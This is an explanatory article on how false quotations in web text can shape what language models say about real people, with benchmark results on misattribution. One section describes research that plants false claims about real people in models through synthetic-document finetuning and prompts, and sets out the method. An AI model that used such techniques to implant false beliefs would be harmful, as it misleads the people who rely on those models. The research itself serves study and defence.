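# Misattributed statements in web text and language models' picture of real people

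## How a false quotation can reach a language model

Misattribution means crediting a statement or view to a person who did not make or hold it. People do this, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns by predicting text, most of it from the web, which contains many false quotations, so the web is an obvious possible source of a chatbot's misattributions. A model can also produce a false credit that never appeared on any web page, and a chatbot that searches before it answers can mix up the search results.

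### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is naming the wrong speaker. Many people credit Albert Einstein with saying that "insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results". Quote Investigator (2017), a website that traces the earliest appearances of well-known sayings, found no substantive evidence that Einstein wrote or said it. The earliest close match came from an unnamed woman at a meeting of Al-Anon, a support organisation for the families of alcoholics, and appeared in a Knoxville newspaper report in October 1981, 26 years after Einstein's death.

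A fabricated quotation has no known speaker. The fact-checking site Snopes found no evidence that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller said a line that social media users share as proof of what "elites" like him think of the average person. Snopes rates the line "unproven", not false. Such cases often remain unproven, because a search can hardly prove that a quotation never had a speaker.

A garbled quotation is attributed to the right person, but its wording has changed. Samuel Johnson once told James Boswell, who had been repeating fashionable platitudes, to "clear your mind of cant". According to a commentary from the broadcaster GBH (2017), somebody added an apostrophe, which turned Johnson's insult into the motivational slogan "clear your mind of can't".

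People also misreport views. The same commentary describes how spurious quotations have produced "apocryphal Lincolns", including one who opposed Prohibition. A reader who has absorbed the view can then repeat it without the quotation, as a plain statement about what Lincoln thought. Such a statement is harder to check than a quotation because there is no exact wording to search for.

### How misquotations spread among people

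Gregory F. Sullivan, a former computer science researcher at Johns Hopkins University, runs Quote Investigator under the name Garson O'Toole. Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain* lists the ten mechanisms of misquotation from O'Toole's book *Hemingway Didn't Say That*. Some are errors of reading or memory, in which a famous name appears near the words on the page ("textual proximity"), resembles the true author's name, or belongs to somebody with a real connection to the true author. Others occur through repetition, when retelling simplifies a sentence or a saying loses its source and becomes a proverb. Novels and films give historical figures lines that audiences later take for real ones, and a few quotations are simply made up. The remaining mechanisms depend on reputation. In "capture", a celebrity repeats a less famous person's words and gets the credit. In "ventriloquy", a remark about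 someone's work seems so apt that readers take it for that person's own words. A "host" is someone so famous that people credit them with quotations they had no contact with, and Twain and Einstein are the standard cases.

Real cases usually combine several of these. In the 1954 film *The Country Girl*, Bing Crosby's character says, "Just about anybody can face a crisis. It's that everyday living that's rough." A 1971 theatre textbook misquoted this, apparently from memory, as "Any idiot can face a crisis", with day-to-day life as the part that exhausts people. It named Clifford Odets as the screenwriter and called him the heir of Anton Chekhov. By 1981 somebody had credited the line to Chekhov. O'Toole thinks a careless reader saw Chekhov's name beside the sentence, or found that it sounded like Chekhov, or both. O'Toole credits George Seaton, who wrote the screenplay, but reached that conclusion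 only after a tip from a reader, more than two years after the first investigation.

In MPR News' *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017), O'Toole says lines drift toward famous names because listeners who hear that a joke is Twain's "are prepared to laugh at it". A famous name can help a line succeed even when the two are a poor match. On Lincoln's birthday in 2017, the Republican National Committee tweeted an adage about the life in your years counting for more than the years in your life, and attributed it to Lincoln. O'Toole traced it to an advertisement for a 1947 book on ageing by the gerontologist Edward Stieglitz, and GBH adds that people began attributing it to Lincoln only around 2000.

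A false quotation can also begin as a paraphrase. In 1993 the columnist Richard Grenier wrote that, as George Orwell had pointed out, people sleep peacefully only because "rough men stand ready to do violence on their behalf". Professor Buzzkill, a history site, notes that Grenier used no quotation marks and was probably summarizing Orwell. *National Review* repeated the wording in 1997, the columnist George Will also used it, and people came to treat it as a quotation from Orwell. The Orwell Society's *Did George Orwell Say* (2026) identifies the closest thing Orwell wrote, a 1945 remark that pacifists are able to renounce violence only "because others are committing violence on their behalf", which expresses roughly the same view in different words. The attribution has since begun to change again, and a reader on Literature Stack Exchange knew a version of the sentence as Churchill's.

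Quotation sites then spread quotations, accurate or not. Sylvester (2019), in *Did Oscar Wilde Say, ‘Be Yourself; Everyone Else Is Already Taken’?*, found no credible source linking that line to Wilde. Yet Penguin, a major literary publisher, includes it without a source in *12 of the best Oscar Wilde quotes* (2019). It is also at the top of Goodreads' *Popular quotes*, under a notice that members add the quotations and Goodreads does not verify them. These pages do not show who copied whom, so readers cannot tell whether sites that agree have each checked the quotation or only copied one another.

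One fully documented copy is in *english quotes*, a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The dataset's maker scraped the quotations from Goodreads, and the description suggests using them to train models that generate quotations. The first row lists Oscar Wilde as the author of the "Be yourself" line, but its topic tags include "misattributed-oscar-wilde". A model trained on only the quotation and author columns would learn the error without the correction in the tags. The maker also deleted the tag "attributed-no-source" from every row because it didn't describe the quotation's topic, though it was probably the most useful tag for anyone checking where a quotation came from.

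### From web page to answer

The "insanity" sentence could, for example, reach a model from Scientific American's *Taking Einstein's Advice*, a personal essay on the magazine's former blog network. The essay opens by stating that Einstein gave the definition and later concludes that he was right. It is fluent and appears on a respected site. Whether any given model learned from this page is a separate question, but the route such a page would take is well documented.

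The first step is a crawl, in which a program copies web pages in bulk. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes archives of these copies, collected 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. A crawl records what a page contained on the day of the visit, so the attribution it captures can depend on the date. Goodreads at one time credited Apple's "Here's to the crazy ones" text to Steve Jobs, while the copy in the scraped dataset credits the advertising writer Rob Siltanen.

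Developers then filter the collected pages. Most companies keep their filters private, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full procedure for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. They then deleted exact copies, near-copies, and finally repeated passages within the remaining pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. None of these steps checks whether a statement is credited to the right person, so they would not remove an essay for falsely attributing a quotation to Einstein.

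Removing duplicates does little to reduce this repetition, either. The procedure targets whole documents or repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. The insanity sentence is only about 85 bytes long, and different essays that quote it count as separate documents.

The model's builders sample and weight the remaining text to form the training corpus, from which the model learns. The Olmo 3 corpus for the main stage of training contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1 percent of it, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent.

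A language model is trained to predict the next token in its corpus. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, for the token that came next. Averaged over the corpus, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine out of ten passages that name a source for the insanity line name Einstein, the best prediction gives Einstein 90 percent, whoever first said it. Articles that debunk the attribution can also add to the count. The Quote Investigator entry reprints a Texas prosecutor's 1990 remark beginning "Einstein once said that insanity is", and predicting those words correctly means predicting the false attribution. The surrounding paragraphs contain the correction, so a model trained on enough such text can learn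 both the popular credit and that it is wrong.

After training, a language model no longer contains the corpus, only the weights. What it can say from its weights alone is its stored knowledge, which can include famous sentences word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) includes a control test on four books that came out after every model involved was trained, so the models should have been unable to reproduce anything distinctive from them. The researchers still extracted a passage from one of the books, *Careless People*, but it was a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* that had appeared many times elsewhere in the training data. This is good evidence that models store much-copied quotations, but it doesn't show whether they store the right name with them.

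Examples of language models naming the wrong person when asked who said something are easy to find. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a study of how to make a model's answers more truthful, records an unmodified model crediting Plato with "Only the dead have seen the end of war", which George Santayana wrote. That misattribution is common, so the model may well have picked it up from its training data, though its being common does not prove that.

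For open models, researchers can search the training data for the wording of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds every long, distinctive phrase in a model's answer that also occurs verbatim in its training data, searching 3.2 billion documents in about five seconds. They warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer, since the phrase may have been in the corpus and played no part. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can also assign a quotation to an author with no exact match to draw on, because it may infer that "this is the type of quotation that [author] would have said". This is the same ventriloquy that O'Toole describes in careless readers.

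Many chatbots add one more step, retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and places them in the model's input. Liu and colleagues name Bing Chat, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples. Retrieved documents reach the model without going through the crawl and the training corpus, and they don't change its weights. For the insanity question, the system might fetch the Quote Investigator entry, the Scientific American essay, or both. It might instead fetch a page that another model wrote. The model then has to compose an answer from the documents it receives.

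### What researchers mean by a model belief

A single wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned, since the model may answer differently when the question is reworded. Researchers therefore use "belief" for a claim that the model asserts, reasons from and defends across many differently worded questions. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the word. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that models know things about the world, that knowing implies believing, and that truth is the standard by which a belief succeeds or fails. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set stricter conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work uniformly across subjects, and be in use when the model produces its output. Researchers can run the tests without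 settling either question or making any claim about consciousness.

The most thorough tests are in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which planted false claims in a model and measured how deeply the model absorbed them. The most successful method was synthetic document finetuning, further training on machine-written articles, textbook pages and papers that all treat the claim as true. For each claim, the researchers mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim about a real person was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, when he actually joined.

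The researchers tested for three signs that a model believed a claim. First, the claim should affect tasks that never mention it, so a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven. Second, the claim should survive challenges, including a warning that the model has just been trained on something false and a four-turn debate with a second model. Third, the model's internal activity should resemble its activity on true statements, which the researchers checked with probes, simple classifiers that read the activity directly. Claims planted by synthetic documents mostly passed, except for those that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. In the strictest probe test, on a smaller model, the probes could not distinguish three of five invented events from before the model's knowledge cutoff from genuine knowledge.

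This is relevant to misquotation because false attributions are nearly always plausible. Nothing in basic physics or history rules out Einstein having made a remark about insanity. But the planted documents all agreed with one another, unlike documents on the web. The experiment shows that false training text can produce a belief about a real person, but not how often stray misquotations, mixed in with their corrections, have done so.

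A false claim in a model's input behaves differently from one in its weights. When Slocum and colleagues merely instructed a model to accept a claim, it often complied but gave way when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a response as belief only if the model acts on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. An unmodified model did so 9 percent of the time on simple questions. Training on documents about ten thousand other false facts raised the rate to 86 percent for facts the model had never seen, but it still yielded to push-back more readily than a model trained on the single fact. These claims were given as instructions, not search results, so the parallel with retrieval is loose. The results still suggest that an error a chatbot picks up from a fetched page will usually last only as long as the page is in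 its input, whereas an error in its weights will recur in every conversation.

A language model can credit someone with words or views that are not theirs in three ways. In learned misattribution, the model repeats a false attribution from its training text. In invented misattribution, it produces a false attribution that was not in its training text. In answer-time misattribution, it introduces the error while summarising or combining documents it has just retrieved.

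## How often models credit words to the wrong person

Researchers have measured how often models name the wrong speaker, but they have rarely traced where the wrong name came from. Most of their tests give the model no web access. The error rates therefore combine misattributions the model learned in training with ones it invented, and include almost none that came from search results.

### Short quotations

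The most detailed test is AttriBench, which four researchers at New York University built for *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. It measures whether models credit some groups of people less reliably than others. The researchers started from an existing collection of 500,000 quotations, in which 82 percent of the authors are White and 64 percent are men. The White men are also better known, with about three times as many Google results per name as the Black women. A model that was simply more accurate for famous people would look biased on this collection.

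The researchers therefore matched authors by fame. For each Black woman (the smallest group), a program looked for a Black man, a White woman and a White man whose names return a similar number of Google results, then drew the same number of quotations from all four. This produced a main set of 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. A second set, with 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, balances Asian, Black, Latino and White authors in the same way but ignores gender. Each quotation is 5 to 30 words long, and no author has more than ten quotations.

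The researchers then asked eleven models two kinds of question. For the direct question, they asked the model to identify the author. For the indirect question, they asked it to summarize briefly the context in which the quotation was written, and it could choose whether to name anybody. Each model answered each question three times, in no more than one sentence, and the researchers averaged the results.

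On the main set, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7 percent of quotations when asked directly and 13.0 percent when asked indirectly. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about the same on the direct question. At least six of the other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored below 10 percent, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came last with 1.7 percent.

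Low accuracy alone doesn't prove misattribution, because declining to answer also lowers a model's accuracy. The researchers report missing names separately, so subtracting the shares of correct and missing names from 100% gives the share of wrong names.

| Model and question | Right name (%) | Wrong name (%) | No name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7 | 60.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
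| Kimi K2.5, direct | 22.5 | 66.5 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, indirect | 16.4 | 49.2 | 34.4 |

Asked directly, GPT-5.1 credited three in five quotations to the wrong person. It could have declined to name anyone, as models sometimes did with replies such as "I cannot attribute this quote". But less accurate models did not reliably decline more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite declined for only 10 percent of quotations and named the wrong person for at least 80 percent. The lowest scorer, gpt-oss-120b, declined most often, for about a quarter of quotations, and still named the wrong person for 73 percent.

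The researchers correctly read the drop in accuracy on indirect questions as a sign that models can identify more authors than they name when asked indirectly. But the number of wrong names fell just as steeply. About 31 percent of the names GPT-5.1 gave were right with either type of question, as were about 25 percent of those from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. If the models had been leaving out uncertain names, a larger share of the remaining names should have been right, so uncertainty seems to have had little to do with the omissions.

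Across models, accuracy was much higher for more famous authors, and this relation was strongest in the most accurate models. The researchers measured fame by the number of Google results. Because that measure is rough, they also counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, an open training corpus. The two counts correlated strongly, at 0.85 in the main set and 0.77 in the second. This fits the idea that models learn attributions from text, since they do best on people whose names probably appeared most often in their training data. It doesn't show that the particular quotations were in that data.

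Most of the quotations are obscure. The researchers searched Google for a sample of 3,188, using each quotation's full wording and its author's name, and the median number of results was only 30 to 36, depending on the group. So the scores are a poor guide to how models handle a line that thousands of pages repeat, such as the one about insanity.

Gaps between groups remained after the matching. In the main set, every model was most accurate on White men, and GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored roughly ten points higher on them than on any other group. Accuracy was lowest for Black women. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate on White authors as on Latino or Asian authors. Missing names followed a similar pattern. Under the indirect question, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47 percent of White men's quotations and 64 percent of Black women's.

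When the researchers searched for names and wordings together, the averages were similar across the four groups, with Black women's slightly the highest. This counts against the idea that the gaps arise because the web pairs White men's names with their words more often. The researchers acknowledge that they have not captured fame perfectly, and the cause of the gaps remains open.

### When the answer is in the input

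The researchers also ran the test with the correct author supplied. Each prompt included the quotation in question and the four most similar to it, all with their authors. When asked directly, the models were nearly perfect. The wrong names in the main test therefore reflect missing or inaccessible knowledge, not difficulty repeating a name.

When asked indirectly, some models still omitted the right author. GPT-5.1 did so for about 4 percent of quotations and Claude 4.6 Sonnet for about 1 percent, though the researchers tested these two on a smaller sample of 1,200 because of the cost. The figure was about 20 percent for gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Some models also still showed gaps between groups. In the second set, gpt-oss-120b failed to name the author for 32 percent of quotations from Latino authors and 16 percent of those from White authors. Adding "mentioning the author if relevant"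 to the question brought every model close to perfect, so most of these omissions came from how the models interpreted the request.

Attribution is harder for a chatbot that searches the web than it was in AttriBench, which always supplied the right pair and marked it as an exact match with a similarity score of 1.0. A real search can miss the right page or return several that conflict.

### How far to trust the AttriBench scores

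The researchers switched off reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, in every model that allowed it. They set gpt-oss-120b to its lowest reasoning level. Reasoning might help a model detect that a line is unfamiliar, or lead it to a plausible guess based on style, so it is hard to say whether limiting reasoning raised or lowered the error rates. Users who leave reasoning on, or let the chatbot search, may see quite different error rates.

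The one-sentence limit also leaves little room for an answer like "often attributed to Einstein, but probably not his". The program that sorted the answers looked for anything resembling an author's name, so it would probably have counted that answer as naming Einstein. A second model agreed with 99 percent of 1,000 sampled decisions, so this probably didn't cause a large error on AttriBench. It would be a bigger problem in a test of famous misquotations.

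The answer key can also be wrong, because ready-made collections of quotations contain false attributions, as Goodreads does. If the key credited Einstein with the insanity line, a model that corrected the mistake would be marked wrong. The researchers dropped every quotation that the original collection listed under more than one author. They also checked 100 quotations from each set by hand and found that two of the 200 were misattributed.

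That is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Even at that rate, fewer than 300 quotations in the main set would have the wrong author, far too few to explain GPT-5.1's wrong names. A more serious weakness is that the researchers don't say which records they checked the quotations against. If they used popular quotation sites, they would have missed the most widespread misquotations.

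Dropping the disputed quotations cleaned the answer key, but it also removed many of the cases where a model might repeat a popular error, because a line that circulates under several names is more likely than most to be a misquotation. The published results don't list the wrong names the models gave, so we can't tell whether they were mostly people like Twain and Einstein, whom O'Toole calls "hosts", or little-known writers in the same field as the real author.

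AttriBench is good evidence that models readily name the wrong person for an obscure quotation. It is much weaker evidence about famous misquotations.

### Passages from well-known novels

In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) gave three open models a task that should have been easier. They split the ten most popular books of one month on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, into 400-word passages and asked the models who wrote each one. They then read the answers for 162 randomly chosen passages per book. The correct answers are in little doubt, since nobody disputes that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.

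The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, named the right author for 72.4 percent of passages on average. It was also among the models that scored below 10 percent on AttriBench, so the same model can do well or badly depending on the length of the extract and the fame of its author.

Accuracy varied widely between books. In the 2024 preprint by Adewumi and colleagues, Mixtral named the right author for all 162 passages from *Pride and Prejudice* and all 162 from *Great Expectations*. Three of the ten books were by Tobias Smollett, an eighteenth-century Scottish novelist, and Mixtral named him for only 87 of their 486 passages and someone else for 381. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, never named Smollett for any of them.

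Downloads don't explain this, because each of Smollett's books had about twice as many as *Great Expectations*. In the published version, the researchers found that accuracy instead followed how often the book's title occurs in Wikipedia. That fits AttriBench's finding on fame and suggests that having the book in the training corpus isn't enough. A model probably also needs other text that connects the book with its author. The pattern is only suggestive, because the sample was ten books, three of them by one man.

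Adewumi and colleagues also proposed a score for false attribution, the Simple Hallucination Index. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact.) They sorted answers into correct ones (*c*), wrong names (*o*) and unknown (*u*), out of a total *t*, and defined the index as

SHI = *o*/(*o* + *u*) × (1 − *c*/*t*).

Every answer falls into one of the three groups, so *t* = *c* + *o* + *u*, and the formula for the index reduces to *o*/*t*, the share of passages for which the model named the wrong person. Mixtral's index for Smollett's *Roderick Random* was 0.87.

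The share of passages credited to the wrong author is worth reporting next to accuracy because a more accurate model doesn't always make fewer of these errors. In the preprint, Mixtral was right for 74 percent of passages and Meta's LLaMA-2-13B for 42 percent, yet they named the wrong author about equally often, for 25 and 27 percent. LLaMA-2 gave no usable name for most of the rest. Those replies weren't necessarily cautious, since the "unknown" group includes blank replies and one in which the model wrote a multiple-choice question about the text and answered that instead.

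All three models date from 2023 or early 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the exact rates are out of date. But AttriBench found the same dependence on an author's fame in newer models.

### Facts about people

OpenAI describes its PersonQA test as "questions and publicly available facts about people". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, could find no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the questions concern what a person said or believed. The test is still relevant, because a model that gets a person's career wrong may well get their opinions wrong too.

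The scores come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety-testing reports it publishes with new models. The earliest known scores are in the card for the reasoning model o1 (OpenAI, 2024). Later scores are in the April 2025 card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and the newest are in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published that August.

| Card | Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
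|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 52 | 20 |
| December 2024 | o1-preview | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| December 2024 | o1-mini | 20 | 27 | 53 |
| April 2025 | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| August 2025 | o4-mini | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 49 | 21 |
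| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 53 | 31 |

OpenAI publishes the right and wrong rates, and the last column is 100 percent minus their sum. Both rates appear to be shares of all questions, with the last column covering those the model declined or failed to answer. OpenAI says that the test measures accuracy "on attempted answers", but if the rates covered only attempted answers, they would add up to 100 percent.

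On that reading, o1 left 37 percent of questions unanswered and o3, the newer model, left 8 percent. o3 got more answers right than o1 and twice as many wrong. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which the drop in unanswered questions supports. But o3 was also less reliable when it did answer, with 36 percent of its answers wrong against 25 percent for o1. The share of questions it answered was 29 percentage points higher, made up of 12 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones. OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the result.

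Model size also seems to matter. The smaller models have less knowledge of people, and most of them make more errors, as OpenAI notes. The exception is o1-mini, which was right less often than GPT-4o-mini but wrong only about half as often, because it left more than half the questions unanswered.

Comparing rates from different cards is risky. Between April and August 2025, o4-mini's rate of wrong answers fell from 48 to 36 percent while its accuracy stayed the same. According to the o1 card, exact numbers "may vary slightly" with updates and prompts, but a 12-point drop is larger than that suggests. GPT-4.5 is hard to compare with other models for the same reason. Its own card, from February 2025, gave a rate of 19 percent, according to the news site Techzine.

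OpenAI has since moved to other tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on all subjects, but none for PersonQA. For GPT-5 itself, OpenAI reported results for longer answers, including biographies of notable people, with web browsing on. Average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 percent across the models and tests. These rates are much lower than the PersonQA figures, but they are weak evidence of what the models had stored, because the models could look things up.

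OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports hallucination results from real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI counted how often the new model made any error in the same conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on both counts. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. It also doesn't separate errors about people from other errors, so the results, though encouraging, don't show how often a 2026 model is wrong about a person.

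### What nobody has measured

Some researchers have begun to treat accuracy about individuals as a subject of its own. *Personal Data Accuracy in LLMs* calls it a "novel and overdue direction in privacy research". Reliable answer keys are hard to get for people who aren't famous. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, solved this by testing 29 models on his own biography, so that he could mark the answers from personal knowledge. He also found that strong models could do much of the marking if they were given a list of known false claims. His test is limited to one person.

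No published benchmark appears to measure how often current models endorse known misquotations across a large set of documented cases. TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, includes only a small group of such questions. Published benchmarks also don't appear to measure how often chatbots misstate living people's views in ordinary use, although the FOE benchmark covers public figures' stances, and broadcasters have checked quotations in AI assistants' answers about the news.

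Researchers could build the first of these tests fairly easily. Quote Investigator has already documented the origins of many misquotations, and the quotations that AttriBench dropped because they appeared under several names would supply more candidates. The test would need to include both "Who said this?" and "Did Einstein say this?", because a model may give the correction only when the question casts doubt on the attribution. It would also have to accept "nobody knows" as a correct answer, because the origin of many of these lines is unknown.

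## The view that models repeat the web's errors

The simplest explanation for a model's misattributions is that it learned them from its training text. On this view, people made the original mistake, and a chatbot that credits Einstein with the insanity line is repeating the attribution found in most of its training text on the quote. Google has similarly described its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as reflecting what is on the web.

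### Accurate about the text, wrong about the man

Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 pages that name a source for the insanity line. Of these, 900 credit Einstein, who never said it, and 100 credit somebody else. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "Einstein" at the point where the name comes. The penalty is −log *q* on the 900 pages and, if we treat all the other names as one alternative, −log(1 − *q*) on the remaining 100. The average penalty is

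*L*(*q*) = −0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*).

The slope of the penalty, −0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*), is zero when *q* = 0.9, so the best predictor gives "Einstein" a probability of 0.9, which matches the text even though the attribution is false. With natural logarithms, the penalty there is about 0.33. A model that gave Einstein only 10 percent would be closer to the truth, but its penalty would be 2.08, more than six times as high, and further training would push it back towards 0.9.

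The way a chatbot picks its words can make it repeat an error more often than the web does. A model that always gives its most probable answer will name Einstein every time, whether 900 of the 1,000 pages credit him or only 501.

The calculation treats the pages as interchangeable, but a model predicts each word from the words before it, and "Einstein probably never said" leads to a different continuation from "As Einstein said". It also assumes that the line appears often enough in the corpus for the model to learn the proportions, which is doubtful for the obscure quotations in AttriBench. Finally, it covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict its corpus. Developers then train chatbots further on example answers and human ratings, which can favor a correction over the popular answer.

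### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls errors of this kind imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that training encourages because they are likely on the model's training distribution. The paper contrasts them with arithmetic errors. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), a mistake that isn't common on the web. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but more imitative falsehoods.

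"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3 prompted to be helpful, answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the unhelpful answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

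The questions were skewed toward ones GPT-3 got wrong. Lin and colleagues tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 with that experience in mind. The low scores could therefore reflect odd phrasing that GPT-3 happened to handle badly.

The researchers checked for this in three ways. When they changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as on most tests. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. A second family of models, GPT-Neo/J, also got worse with size, although the researchers hadn't used it to select questions. This is good evidence that the models had absorbed the misconceptions, but it is indirect because it doesn't rest on finding the false answers in the training text.

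Sixteen of the questions concern misquotations, and the results in *Inference-Time Intervention* imply that an unmodified model got 11 of them wrong. For example, it credited George Washington with "I cannot tell a lie", a line that comes from his early biographer Mason Locke Weems. But when asked what Mark Twain said about false claims of his death, the model answered that Twain said he was "not dead, but only sleeping", which is not a familiar misquotation and which the model may well have made up.

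The researchers then steered the model's internal activity towards truthful answers. This raised the number of right answers only from five to seven, because two answers that had been right became wrong. But the steered model now replied that people often attribute "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato and that it is not in any of his works. Steering doesn't supply facts about Plato, so the correction was probably already in the model's weights when it gave his name earlier. We would expect this from a model trained on many pages that repeat the error and a few that debunk it.

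The finding that larger models are less truthful has not turned into a general rule. Lin and colleagues themselves reported that newer systems did better, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could browse the web. All of them were still far behind people. In *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of 14 models, larger Llama models from Meta made fewer errors than smaller ones on four of the six tasks that called for an answer. When writing biographies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 45 percent of its statements wrong and the 70-billion-parameter version 35 percent. (Parameters are the model's adjustable weights.)

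Those tasks don't target popular misconceptions, so they can't show whether size alone still makes imitative falsehoods worse. Modern chatbots differ in much more than size, especially in the training that follows text prediction. Running TruthfulQA on a current model wouldn't settle the matter either, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and the model may have seen them in training.

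### Names that appear together

A model can also learn an error from text that never states it. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied four open models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. They gave the models unfinished factual sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is", and counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer.

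The models were much more likely to get a fact right if its subject and answer often appeared in the same documents. A program that only counted shared documents did as well as GPT-J, the largest model. Given a list of possible answers for each type of question, it picked the one that appeared with the subject in the most documents, and it was right about 60 percent of the time.

This shortcut fails when a name appears more often with the wrong word than with the right one. GPT-J completed "Tim Mitchell was born in" with London, although the answer key lists Detroit. Tim Mitchell's name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. Similarly, the model named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which belongs to Nokia.

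Overall, 38 percent of GPT-J's errors favoured a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share reached 95 percent for facts whose right answer was among the words that appeared least often with the subject. That increase is partly built into the measure, since the lower the right answer ranks, the more words rank above it. The other 62 percent of all errors need a different explanation. Bigger models were more accurate, but the link with frequency remained, even in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI doesn't publish the training data for those two, so the Pile is only a stand-in for it.

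These counts don't show that anybody wrote that Tim Mitchell was born in London. A document counts if it mentions both names anywhere, and some of the 246 may be about other men called Tim Mitchell. So the error falls between learned misattribution and pure invention, since the two names appear together in the text but the false claim need not. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, by Zhang, Li and Wu, reports a related finding from experiments on teaching models new facts, which is that models tend to learn which words go together instead of the facts that connect them.

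Human readers make the same mistake, which O'Toole calls "textual proximity." The theatre textbook that put Chekhov's name near the line about facing a crisis could also mislead a model, and a search for false credits to Chekhov would not flag that page. However, Kang and Choi tested facts such as birthplaces and owners, and nobody seems to have repeated their analysis on quotations.

Models also appear to learn who is famous from how often people are mentioned, which matters if models, like human readers, attribute stray quotations to famous people. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 400 people in the entire 7.4-trillion-token corpus of the Olmo 3 models. They then asked the models which person in a pair was more popular. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the counts.

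That figure overstates the model's ability, because the researchers chose the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned people from a random sample, and telling the two groups apart is easy. The correlation was 0.60 within the most-mentioned group and only 0.14 within the least-mentioned group. The models can tell fairly well who is well known, but they can barely rank obscure people.

### Two errors that people have tried to trace

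The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," which doesn't name a real technique, is the clearest example of an error that can be traced from bad text to a model's output. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a pseudonymous Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper and flagged it online in November 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, in which a computer had read straight across the columns from "vegetative" to "electron."

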